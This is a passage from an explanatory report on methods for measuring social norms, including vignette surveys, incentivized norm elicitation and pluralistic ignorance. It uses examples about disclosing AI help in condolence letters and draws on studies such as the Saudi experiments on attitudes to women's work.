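When a description is short, respondents have to imagine the details. Reading in church received an average rating of 6.4 in the American survey, and Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. Someone who imagined reading a novel during the sermon would presumably have given a lower rating. Adding detail removes the ambiguity but makes the result apply to fewer situations, because an assistant can infer little about reading a text message from a rating for reading a novel.

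Researchers can also vary something by accident. Steiner and colleagues gave each occupation its own surname and realised only after the survey that any effect of the surname would look like an effect of the occupation. They thought the surnames had a negligible effect, but they could not check this with their design.

The layout seems to matter less. For *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) gave 408 students 20 vignettes each and found no difference between running text and tables. Showing the extreme cases first gave similar results to a random order. Letting students write any number instead of choosing from a rating scale led to more missing answers and other problems. Sauer and colleagues recommend testing tables on more varied samples.

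A pilot survey can catch some of these problems. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) used four formal pilots. A new question meant to catch inattentive respondents made people slower and less satisfied with the survey, so the researchers removed it. Most people also needed 16 to 24 minutes, not the 10 to 15 the researchers had expected. Pilots are good at finding confusion and fatigue, but respondents who misunderstand a scene without noticing won't report it.

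### Answers given to look good

People often give survey answers they think others will approve of, a tendency called social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between a person's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect someone to judge it against a perceived norm. Drawing on Bicchieri's work, the paper treats that norm as a normative expectation. The bias therefore makes private opinion look more like what people believe others expect. If only 30 per cent of staff object to undisclosed letters but most think others expect them to object, a survey might find 50 per cent objecting. It would then understate the gap between private opinion and perceived expectations, which researchers need to measure to detect pluralistic ignorance.

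The size of the bias depends on the topic. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that checked individual answers against records. In Uganda, 85 per cent of the firms that evaded tax did not admit it, whereas Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted matched the register 96 per cent of the time. AI use may also be a sensitive topic. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), a survey of 338 university students, about 60 per cent said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at 90 per cent. The paper attributes the gap mainly to social desirability bias, based on the students' own explanations. But students may overestimate how much their classmates use AI, so the gap does not measure the bias alone.

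Privacy makes answers slightly more honest. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 4.2 per cent of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 per cent online. More elaborate protection can backfire. Bicchieri suggests a secret die roll, but methods of this kind performed poorly in many of the studies where answers could be checked against records. In one set of experiments, fewer than 23 per cent of participants trusted such a method to keep them anonymous, although more than 79 per cent said they had understood it completely.

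Another option is to hide the sensitive comparison. Steiner and colleagues showed each respondent either only male or only female employees, so that respondents couldn't tell the survey was about unequal pay. This works for differences between vignettes, but it doesn't help when the sensitive thing is a single opinion, such as finding a colleague's grief tiresome.

### Judgments and conduct

People may also act differently from how they say they would, even when they answer sincerely. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships to German employers. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to assess nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. A Turkish name lowered an application's chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points but made no significant difference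 in the survey.

Forster and Neugebauer found evidence against the obvious explanation, social desirability. The survey matched real life no better among respondents who were less inclined to give approved answers, or among those who took more time. It also didn't match real life on education, a less sensitive subject. In the survey, applicants who had dropped out of university were 5 points less likely to get an invitation. In real life, they did slightly better than applicants who had never enrolled, though the difference could have been chance.

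The Swiss results are more encouraging. When Hainmueller and colleagues showed respondents two applicants side by side in a table, the estimated effects were on average within 2 percentage points of those in the real votes. When they described a single applicant in a paragraph, they detected no effect of origin, even though this format is the most common and the closest to the voters' actual leaflets. In that format 72 per cent of respondents accepted everyone, against 56 per cent with the paired tables, so the comparison may have made people pay more attention. Even with the paired tables, the predicted rejection rate was 21 per cent, whereas voters had rejected 37 per cent of applicants. A survey can therefore show which features matter without accurately estimating the overall rejection rate.

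Forster and Neugebauer still recommend vignettes for their original purpose, studying attitudes and judgments about what is right. Appropriateness ratings fit that purpose. But their results count against using such ratings to predict what people will do, including how a colleague will treat someone who sent an undisclosed letter. Researchers can instead observe conduct directly, but field experiments like the German one cost more and require deception.

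### Comparing societies

The same words can mean different things in different countries. Delhey, Newton and Welzel found in 2011 that a standard question about whether most people can be trusted worked well in Western and affluent countries but less well elsewhere. The American scenarios would have similar problems abroad. "At a football game" means a different sport in most of the world, and many countries have few dormitory lounges. A researcher can substitute local equivalents, but then people in different countries are no longer rating quite the same thing.

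People may also use the scale differently. One remedy is an anchoring vignette, a fixed description that everyone rates as a reference point. In the Austrian pay survey, respondents first named a fair income for themselves and then judged the others against it. To compare countries, a survey could use an anchor describing someone who reads a colleague's private letter without asking. Suppose people in one country rate this at 1 and an undisclosed AI letter at 4, while people in another rate them at 3 and 6. The AI letter is three points above the anchor in both, so the two-point gap between the countries may only reflect how people use the scale. But this correction assumes that both countries object equally to reading private letters. If one is more tolerant of it, the correction will remove a real difference or create a false one.

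## Paying people to predict the judgments of others

When people rate how appropriate an action is, it is often unclear whose standard they have in mind. Experimental economists avoid this problem by asking people to predict what others will answer and paying them if they are right.

Researchers pay for predictions because they can check them. Nobody can verify what an employee privately thinks of undisclosed AI letters, so researchers cannot reward an honest opinion. But once the employee's colleagues have answered the same question, researchers can count how many objected and compare that number with the employee's guess. The money gives people a reason to think about the guess, and they risk losing it if they give an answer only because it sounds good.

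To find out whether a norm influences what people do, researchers have to ask people what they think others approve of. Watching behaviour isn't enough, as the Ik showed. Görges and Nosenzo (2020) give another example in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*. Shortly before German reunification, more than 90 per cent of East German women took part in the labour market, compared with at most 60 per cent in the West. A stricter norm about motherhood in the West could explain the gap, but so could the East's dense network of nurseries, or employers there who were used to mothers working.

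### The two-step method

Bicchieri and Xiao devised one way to ask people to predict others' judgments for their experiment on conflicting expectations. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) review this and similar methods in *Experimental methods*. Participants first read about a dictator game and say whether the dictator should split the money about equally, but earn nothing for this answer. They then guess how many participants said yes, and earn money if the guess is right.

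Suppose 20 employees say whether a sender should mention that an AI drafted a condolence letter, and 6 say yes. Each then guesses how many said yes, and the average guess is 15. The researcher learns that few of the employees want disclosure, although on average they expect most of their colleagues to want it. The method's main advantage is that it collects both figures from the same people.

Only a correct guess earns the money, so employees do best to give the number they think most likely, which doesn't reveal how sure they are. A yes-or-no question is also crude, and Lane and colleagues replaced it in 2023 with four answers, from "very appropriate" to "very inappropriate". Charness and colleagues point out that using the word "fair" in the question may lead people to think of rewards in proportion to effort, even if they know that a norm of equal shares could apply.

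### The coordination game

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method that pays participants for matching others' ratings instead of asking for their private opinions. Participants read about a situation and a list of possible actions, then rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate. At the end, the experimenter picks one action at random, and everyone who gave it the most common rating in the session earns a bonus.

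The payments don't favour any one rating over another. If everybody rated theft "very appropriate", everybody would earn the bonus. To match each other, participants need an answer that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. Krupka and Weber reasoned that a norm everyone knows would be the natural focal point when the question is about social appropriateness. They left out a neutral rating in case it stood out for other reasons. However, Charness and colleagues cite later work suggesting that people who choose a neutral option do so because they mean it.

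Krupka and Weber tested the method on two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions of the money. The 107 people who rated the standard game and the 92 who rated the bully game earned $5 or $10 for a match. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from −1 (everyone chose "very inappropriate") to 1 (everyone chose "very appropriate").

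| Dictator and recipient end with | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Take nothing | 0.93 |
| $0 and $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

People rate taking money as worse than failing to give it, even when each person ends up with the same amount either way. They disagreed about giving away all $10, which 43 per cent called very appropriate and 26 per cent very inappropriate, but the average rating doesn't show this split.

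A separate group of students then played the games for real money, 52 as dictators in the standard version and 54 in the bully version. To connect their choices with the ratings, Krupka and Weber assumed that people value money and appropriateness:

utility = β × money kept + γ × rating

The choices in the two games gave estimates of 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. Moving from a rating of −1 to a rating of 1 is therefore worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or about $5.66. In the standard game, keeping everything has a utility of 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.80 = 5.07, and splitting equally has a utility of 4.90. In the bully game, splitting equally has the higher utility, at 5.01 compared with 4.89 for keeping everything. The students' choices changed in the same way. In the standard game, 16 dictators kept everything and 8 split equally, while in the bully game 16 kept everything and 18 split equally.

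Part of this agreement is automatic, because the two weights come from the same choices. But the ratings came from people who never played, and Krupka and Weber used them to predict that the bully game would produce more equal splits.

### Misunderstandings and the effect of payment

In the coordination game, a participant who wants the bonus has to guess what others will guess about everyone else. A normative expectation is one level simpler, because it is a belief about what others consider appropriate. The instructions can also confuse participants, who are asked to rate appropriateness but earn the bonus by matching others' ratings.

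Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the two games with 751 Americans to see how much this matters. Some participants played the coordination game, others only rated the actions, and a third group guessed the most common of those ratings. When first asked how they should respond, almost half of those in the coordination game answered wrongly, compared with fewer than a tenth of those who only gave ratings.

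Every method showed that taking was less appropriate than failing to give, but the size of the difference varied. For divisions that favoured the dictator, it was about 0.22 points in the coordination game and 0.43 in the simple ratings. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what others will guess may fall back on the amounts of money, which are the same in the giving and taking games. An assistant that relies on a coordination game could therefore understate the difference between two situations, such as a condolence letter and a party reply.

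The simple ratings also predicted the 2013 dictators' choices best, though only by a small margin. Huffman and colleagues warn against relying on these ratings for controversial subjects, where people's own opinions are more likely to differ from the norm. Their instructions also defined "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is correct or ethical, which is help that ordinary survey respondents don't get.

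Payment had no detectable effect in that study on either the coordination game or guesses about others' ratings. Charness and colleagues report similar results from several other tests of the coordination game, mostly with dictator games, where the norm is well known. They also describe a recent study of newer topics, including drug prices and a lost wallet, in which payment improved answers modestly and reduced bias when people had selfish reasons to misjudge.

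The evidence on the two-step method is more favourable to payment. In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, Plaß asked British participants how appropriate most others would consider a fair share in a dictator game. About 41 per cent of those who could earn 25p for a correct guess chose the most common opinion, "very appropriate", against 28 per cent of those who could not. The difference is significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test, which tests only for the improvement Plaß had predicted. Paying a small amount for guesses is reasonable, but the existing evidence doesn't justify a large budget.

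### False norms and guarded answers

A method can also indicate a norm where there is none. Suppose researchers ask staff whether people should sign condolence letters in blue or black ink, then pay them to guess the more common answer. Even if nobody cares, most might pick black because they have to pick something, and most might guess that others did too, so the results would look like a norm. Charness and colleagues call this a false positive and warn that the two-step method can produce one when it makes people single out an action. In a coordination game, staff could instead rate both colours as very appropriate.

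Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough (2023), in *Measuring Norms*, compared the two methods with a third method that they developed. All three recovered existing norms in everyday settings, but the coordination game was less prone to false positives. It also predicted behaviour better in three versions of the dictator game. Huffman and colleagues found that a set of simple ratings predicted best, but Bogliacino and colleagues did not test those ratings, so the two results are compatible.

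The unpaid question in the two-step method is also open to social desirability bias. Suppose 6 of the 20 employees want disclosure, but another 6 say they do because they think their manager approves of it. A colleague who expects this will guess that 12 people will say they want disclosure, and will earn the money. The payment rewards predicting people's answers, so it can't correct the bias in those answers.

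In a separate paper, *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) tried to produce this problem. They varied the threat that third parties watching the experiment would penalise respondents, which gave some respondents a reason to misreport their opinions about a dictator game. The effect was fairly small and not statistically significant. Further analysis suggested that the bias is more likely when people are aware of the incentives to misreport. But a dictator game between strangers is a mild test. Employees who answer through software their employer provides may be well aware of such incentives.

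### Asking for a whole distribution

To find out how sure people are, newer methods let them divide points among several answers. In a version that Charness and colleagues describe, each participant has 10 points to distribute, and a quadratic scoring rule sets the payment:

payment = α + 2β × pⱼ − β × (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the shares of points on each answer, and pⱼ is the share on the answer that turns out to be correct. With α and β both at 0.5, the payment is between $0 and $1. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on money above.)

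Suppose an employee predicts how a randomly chosen colleague rated an undisclosed condolence letter. The employee puts 6 points on "very inappropriate", 3 on "somewhat inappropriate" and 1 on "somewhat appropriate". The squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, half of which is 0.23. If the colleague chose "very inappropriate", the payment is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.23 = $0.87. If the colleague chose "somewhat appropriate", it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.23 = $0.37.

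The rule encourages honesty. If those shares match the employee's real beliefs, the employee earns 73 cents on average. Putting all ten points on "very inappropriate" would earn $1 six times in ten and nothing otherwise, or 60 cents on average. But spreading the points evenly across all the ratings guarantees 62.5 cents, so someone who dislikes risk may spread their points more evenly than their beliefs justify. An employee who divides the points equally between two ratings may have no idea what colleagues think, or may know that they are evenly split. The version that Charness and colleagues describe therefore also asks participants how confident they are.

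Schmidt's task, which Charness and colleagues also cover, adapts the coordination game. Participants divide 100 tokens among the four appropriateness ratings for an action. Each participant earns €0.20 for every token they put on the rating that receives the most tokens on average. Someone who puts 70 tokens on "somewhat inappropriate" and 30 on "very inappropriate" earns €14 if the first rating receives the most tokens and €6 if the second does. Schmidt found that people complied less with norms they were uncertain about.

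The token counts are not probabilities, though. A participant who thinks "somewhat inappropriate" has a 70 per cent chance of winning would earn an average of €11.60 from the 70–30 division, but €14 from putting all 100 tokens on that rating. Those who spread their tokens are at least partly avoiding risk. Participants also earn nothing for knowing about a minority, so an employee who is sure that a third of the staff feel differently has no reason to put tokens on that third's rating.

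Bogliacino and colleagues address this in their own method by rewarding people according to how much their predicted distribution overlaps with the real one. If an employee predicts a 60–40 division of 100 tokens and the true division is 75–25, the overlap is 60 + 25 = 85. A larger overlap gives a better chance of winning a prize, so people now benefit from predicting the minority's share correctly. However, participants divide the tokens among actions according to their relative moral worth, so two equally admirable actions get 50 each, as do two equally shameful ones.

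### Letting people describe several norms

Even an accurate distribution for each action may not be enough to identify rival norms. Suppose half the staff at a firm think it's appropriate to send an AI-drafted condolence letter with a note about the AI and half don't, and they split the same way on sending it without the note. There could be two camps, one insisting on the note and the other finding it tactless. Or half the staff might accept either letter while the other half think people should write condolence letters themselves. The distributions are the same in both cases, but in the second, adding the note wouldn't change anyone's judgment of the letter.

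To separate such cases, researchers have to know how each person judges all the actions. In *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance*, Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023) designed a norm-drawing task for this. Participants see the possible actions on a screen and mark each as appropriate, inappropriate or neither, which produces a drawing of one norm. They can make up to ten drawings if they think people hold different norms. They then estimate how many out of 100 members of a named group would endorse each norm. Their chance of a prize depends on how much these estimates overlap with the average estimates of other participants.

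In the dictator game and in a three-player game about dividing money, participants reported four to five norms on average. Those who reported only one punished violations more often and more severely. The average may be inflated because the screen had room for ten drawings, which could encourage people to make more than one. But Krupka and Weber's ratings for giving everything away also suggest that people disagree about parts of the dictator game, even though it is simple.

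Researchers can get a rougher indication by asking about more than one action. When Plaß asked 108 participants about both a fair share and a low one, two-thirds expected others to approve only of the fair share, while a quarter expected them to approve of both. Plaß takes this as a sign of multiple normative expectations, but it could also reflect a single norm that permits either share.

The table compares the methods in four situations. Some entries follow from how the payments work and have not had a direct test.

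| Method | One shared norm | No norm | Two rival norms | People unsure of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Found, together with private views | Possible false positive | Private views split, but each person gives one guess | Hidden by yes-or-no answers |
| Coordination game | Found, with a rating for each action | Fewer false positives | Two peaks that are hard to interpret | Ratings vary, as they do when people disagree |
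| Points with quadratic scoring | Points gather on one answer | Points on actions don't separate approval from indifference | Points gather on two answers | Points spread out, and a confidence question helps |
| Tokens over ratings | Tokens gather on one rating | Untested | Only the most popular rating pays | Tokens spread out |
| Norm drawing | One main drawing | Neutral drawings | Separate drawings, each with a share | Hard to tell from a belief in several norms |

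For a well-known norm, the choice of method matters little. Lane and colleagues got consistent results from the coordination game and their four-answer version of the two-step method. When the norm is unclear, small features of a task may influence the answers. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment in which smiling and frowning faces beside the ratings seemed to distort answers only where there was no clear norm. The researchers could not reproduce this effect in a second study.

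### When norms are in flux

Charness and colleagues expect both the two-step method and the coordination game to do poorly when norms are changing, and cite a 2024 study by Kimbrough and colleagues. That study used the coordination game to examine how reported norms differed between people and within the same people over time. The differences followed a pattern, which suggested several distinct norms instead of random error. According to Panizza and colleagues, earlier work by Kimbrough's team identified five types of belief behind the average in the dictator game. Two different cultures had very similar averages, but there was some evidence that their mix of types differed.

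If two places can have the same average with different mixes of norms, one place's mix could also change over two years while its average hardly moves. Even when the average does change, it may not match anyone's judgment. Suppose staff who hold an older norm rate an undisclosed letter as very inappropriate (−1), and staff who hold a newer one rate it as somewhat appropriate (⅓). If the share who hold the older norm falls from 70 to 40 per cent, the average rises from −0.6 to −0.2. A reader would conclude that people mildly disapprove, when most now approve and the rest strongly object.

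Participants in a coordination game also have a reason not to report their own norm. As long as they expect others to choose the older rating, they earn more by choosing it too, even if they and most of their colleagues have changed their minds. The measured norm could therefore stay at −1 and then jump without warning once people notice the change. The delay can reflect the norm itself, because people's expectations can lag behind opinion and Bicchieri's definition makes those expectations part of the norm.

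The two-step method could give such a warning, since the unpaid question would show private opinion changing. The paid guess is less useful during a change because some staff notice it before others. If those who have noticed guess that 5 of their 20 colleagues want disclosure and those who haven't guess 15, an average of 10 hides the difference. Researchers can partly avoid this by keeping the individual guesses and asking for distributions. Charness and colleagues say that very little work has examined how norms change or emerge, so nobody yet knows how well the newer methods would track a changing norm.

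### What an assistant could ask its users

An assistant with many users could ask short questions of those who consent, most practically with the two-step method. A user could say whether a colleague should mention AI help with a condolence letter, and then guess how many out of 100 office workers in their country said yes. The developer could pay a small bonus for guesses within five points, since few people would get the exact number. The developer should check the guesses against a representative sample of office workers, because the assistant's users may have different opinions from office workers in general.

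The coordination game needs no such sample, and participants don't have to reveal their private opinions, which helps with sensitive subjects. It also works for hypothetical situations, where there is no true answer to check. But Charness and colleagues rank it among the more complicated methods. Half of users may misread it, and there is little room in a chat window to explain it to them. The question would also have to emphasise the relevant group. Studies that Charness and colleagues cite found that people did not draw on the standards of their own subgroup, such as Republicans or Democrats, unless the experiment drew attention to that identity.

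Users could also cheat in a way that laboratory participants cannot, by asking the assistant what most people will choose. In a coordination game, copying the assistant's estimate pays if enough others copy it, whether or not it is accurate. The developer would then be collecting the assistant's own estimate from its users. In the two-step method, copying pays only if the estimate matches the opinions people gave, so it does less harm to the private answers. But the guesses would no longer show what users themselves expect.

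People can divide ten points among four ratings on a phone, and the survey can explain the quadratic rule in a sentence or two with a link to the formula. Norm drawing takes longer and suits a paid panel better. A developer could save it for subjects on which answers to the simpler questions form two peaks. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024) have already used it for contested political topics in *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*.

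The developer would also have to protect people in small groups. If an assistant told a user that four of their five teammates object to undisclosed letters, the user might work out who the fifth is. The assistant also shouldn't put the question to someone while they are writing to a bereaved colleague. It may be able to ask uninvolved people instead, because *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) found that ratings for a dictator game were stable whether they came from dictators, recipients or people with no stake in it. That may not hold for condolence letters, which bystanders might judge differently from the bereaved.

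## Pluralistic ignorance: when most people misread their group

In the earlier example of the two-step method, 6 of 20 employees wanted senders to mention AI help in a condolence letter, but the average guess was that 15 did. In an office like that, people who don't want such a note might still add one for colleagues who don't want it either. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when many people wrongly believe that most others hold a different view from their own. An assistant that detects it has to decide whether to base its advice on what people want or on what they think others want.

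### What counts as pluralistic ignorance

Some researchers use the term more loosely. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the field, applies it to any systematic error that group members share about their peers' attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. This definition covers a group in which 87 per cent hold a view but the members guess that only 63 per cent do. The strict definition excludes that case because the members still know that most of the group holds the view.

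Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with other situations. The invented figures below describe objections to undisclosed AI-drafted letters in four offices.

| Situation | Object in private | Object aloud | Average guess at private objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| False consensus alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pretence that fools nobody | 20% | 70% | 20% |
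| Open disagreement | 50% | 50% | 50% |

False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how common one's own view is. In the second office, suppose the objectors guess that 40 per cent object and everyone else guesses 15. The average guess is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 20 per cent, which is correct because the errors cancel out. Researchers therefore look for false consensus by checking whether people's guesses correlate with their own views, and for pluralistic ignorance by comparing the average guess with the truth. A group can have both. If the first office's objectors guessed 87 per cent and the others 72, the average would still be 75.

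In the third office, people say things they don't believe, perhaps because the manager dislikes AI, but they know that their colleagues are pretending too. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. It can cause pluralistic ignorance, since people who hear only the professed views may think they are sincere. In the fourth office, people disagree and know that they do.

### From fraternities to student drinking

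The social psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in 1931. Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University. Most white fraternity members said they did not personally object to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. Those in favour of admission wrongly believed they were in the minority.

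Later researchers found the same kind of error on a national scale. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* attributes many such cases to a lag, in which people's private attitudes change before their beliefs about the group do.

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Over a semester, men's private attitudes moved towards what they believed the norm was, while women's did not. A mistaken belief about a group can therefore become true, and a survey taken afterwards would show no gap between the belief and the group's actual attitudes.

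Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether telling people about the error helps. Some new students discussed pluralistic ignorance about drinking, and others discussed how to make decisions in a drinking situation. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

### The Saudi experiment

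The best-known attempt to correct a misperceived norm concerns women's work in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. In October 2017, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35 with at least some college education (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They answered anonymously on their phones, and every other chair faced backwards so nobody could see a neighbour's answers.

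In private, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low. But the median guess was 67 per cent, so at least half of the men knew that most others supported women's work and misjudged only the size of the majority. Under the strict definition, only the supporters who guessed below half showed pluralistic ignorance. Underestimating the majority could still influence a man who worries that a third of his neighbours would disapprove.

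A random half of the men then saw a chart of the true support in their session. Everyone chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who saw the chart, 32.0 per cent chose the service, compared with 23.5 per cent of those who did not. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups fell from 31 to 28 per cent, which could be chance. This suggests that beliefs about other men influenced the choice, though the difference between the chart's effects on the two groups was not statistically significant.

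Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone.

| Husbands' answers | No chart | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife works outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess at neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

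The difference in employment could be chance, and the interview figures amount to about 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other. All of this was also reported by the husbands, some of whom may have guessed from the chart which answers the researchers hoped for. The last row shows that the correction only partly lasted. These men had seen that nearly nine in ten men in a room of neighbours agreed, but months later they estimated support in the neighbourhood at little more than half.

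A second experiment measured what women did rather than what husbands reported. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work as interviewers, by phone from home or, for 20 per cent more pay, face to face in shopping malls. It told a random group of them that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to about 33 per cent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to about 26 per cent.

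Saudi men may underestimate other men's support for women working outside the home partly because they rarely discuss it. In a 2020 survey of 703 married Saudi men, respondents underestimated support by an average of 4 percentage points if their male friends and relatives discussed the subject very often, and by 40 if they discussed it very rarely. But men who expect disapproval may also avoid the subject, so causation could run in either direction. Men's perceptions may also lag behind changes in opinion, but the lag would have to be long, because the Arab Barometer survey had already found in 2010–2011 that 79 per cent of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 thought a married woman could work outside the home if she wished.

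### Other countries and other questions

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, looked for the same error in 60 countries, with 66,214 respondents in 2020 and 2021. In every country, a majority supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated that support. On average, support was 91.3 per cent and the guesses were 20.6 points lower. But people don't always think their society is more conservative than it is. In 20 countries, they overestimated support for employers giving women priority when hiring for leadership positions, including by 20 points in Poland.

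The pattern was different in rural north-west Bangladesh, where Iversen, Barooah and colleagues questioned a man and a woman in each of 903 households for *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?* (2026). Only 45 per cent of the women and 41 per cent of the men approved of the woman in their household working outside the home. For selling fish in the local market, approval was 21 per cent among women and 17 per cent among men. Iversen and colleagues conclude that people in the majority judged opinion in their villages accurately, while those in the minority overestimated support for their own side, an error called false consensus. They see little use in correcting beliefs there, because there is no hidden majority to reveal.

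But their measure of accuracy is rough. Participants predicted the most common answer in their village, not a percentage, and the paper compares the share who predicted approval with the share who approved. If 55 per cent of a village objected and everyone knew it, nobody would predict approval, and the villagers would seem to underestimate approval by 45 points. The study is stronger evidence about private opinion. Its questions were about the respondent or his wife, whereas those in the 60-country poll were about women in general, and a man may support women's freedom to work without wanting his own wife to sell fish.

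A survey of Saudi students also shows that people can misread their group on one question but not on a related one. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students in Riyadh three times during 2020. Like the married men, the students underestimated support for women working outside the home. But only 14 per cent of the male students and 23 per cent of the female students disagreed that family life suffers when a mother works full-time, and the students did not underestimate the size of this minority. Someone who asked only whether women should be allowed to work would have missed the more restrictive norm.

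In the third round, a random half of the students saw the true support for women's work. This had no clear effect on their own expectations of working or on what they would pay for help with a CV. Students who saw the correction guessed that 21 per cent of male students rejected the idea that a preschool child suffers when the mother works, while those who didn't see it guessed 29 per cent. Correcting one belief had apparently made another more pessimistic, though only in male students' guesses. Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that worries about family life may have outweighed the good news about work.

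An earlier experiment with Saudi women students, *Information and Social Norms*, had a more encouraging result. The women underestimated how many of their peers expected to work, and giving them information raised their own expectations of working. However, the information covered the labour market as well as their peers' plans, so correcting their misperception may not explain the whole effect.

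### Did people hide their real views?

If many Saudi men had claimed to support women working only to please the researchers, the 87 per cent figure could have been too high and the low guesses accurate. The survey could also have understated support, because a man who feared his neighbours' disapproval might hide his support even when answering anonymously.

A list experiment estimates how many people agree with a sensitive statement without asking anyone to reveal their own view of it. The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. One group sees several ordinary statements, and the other sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody learns which ones they chose. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

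Suppose the sensitive statement is that it is wrong to send a condolence letter without mentioning that an AI drafted it. People who see three ordinary statements about office manners agree with 1.4 on average, and people who see all four agree with 1.7. The estimate is

1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3, or 30 per cent.

If 50 per cent agree when the researcher asks directly, about 20 points of that may be politeness.

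The cover has a price. If each group has 500 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is

√(0.9² / 500 + 0.9² / 500) = 0.057, or 5.7 points.

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 41 per cent. A direct question to 500 people would have a standard error of about 2 points, and a list experiment would need about 6,500 people to match it. The method is therefore better suited to national surveys than to surveys of a single office. It also reveals the view of anyone who agrees with all the statements or none of them, so researchers should choose ordinary statements that few people would accept or reject as a set.

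In their national survey of about 1,500 married men, Bursztyn and colleagues used three statements about the labour market as the ordinary statements. Support for women's work was 80 per cent in the list experiment and 82 per cent in the direct question. If the counts varied as much as in the example, the list estimate could be off by 9 or 10 points. Even then, support would be well above the average guess of about 57 per cent, so polite answers can't explain the gap.

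The 60-country study did not include a list experiment, but Bursztyn and colleagues checked for polite answers in other ways. In almost every country, the interviewer's gender made no significant difference to people's stated opinions. Some respondents guessed how many people would say they agreed, others guessed how many would truly agree, and their guesses were nearly the same. In a separate American survey on priority for women in hiring, 35 per cent agreed when asked directly and 32 per cent agreed under a method that hid individual answers, a difference that could easily be chance. These checks make widespread pretence unlikely, though a respondent who gave a polite answer might also assume that everyone else was sincere.

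### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Careless or uncertain guesses are harder to rule out. When the true figure is 87 per cent, a guess can be at most 13 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. People who have no idea and pick a number at random will average about 50. To bring the Saudi average down to 63, about 65 per cent of the men would have to guess at random while the rest knew the exact figure:

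0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 87 ≈ 63.

That is a lot of guesswork for men who knew half the room, but a smaller amount could account for part of the gap.

The 60-country data show a similar pull towards the middle. For women's freedom to work, the line that best fits the countries is

average guess = 7.6 + 0.69 × actual support.

When support is 87 per cent, the line predicts a guess of about 68 per cent, so the Saudi men's guess of 63 per cent was not far from what is usual elsewhere. Bursztyn and colleagues take the pull as a sign that people give too much weight to minority views, perhaps because the media cover both sides equally. They acknowledge that errors in measuring people's beliefs could also flatten the line.

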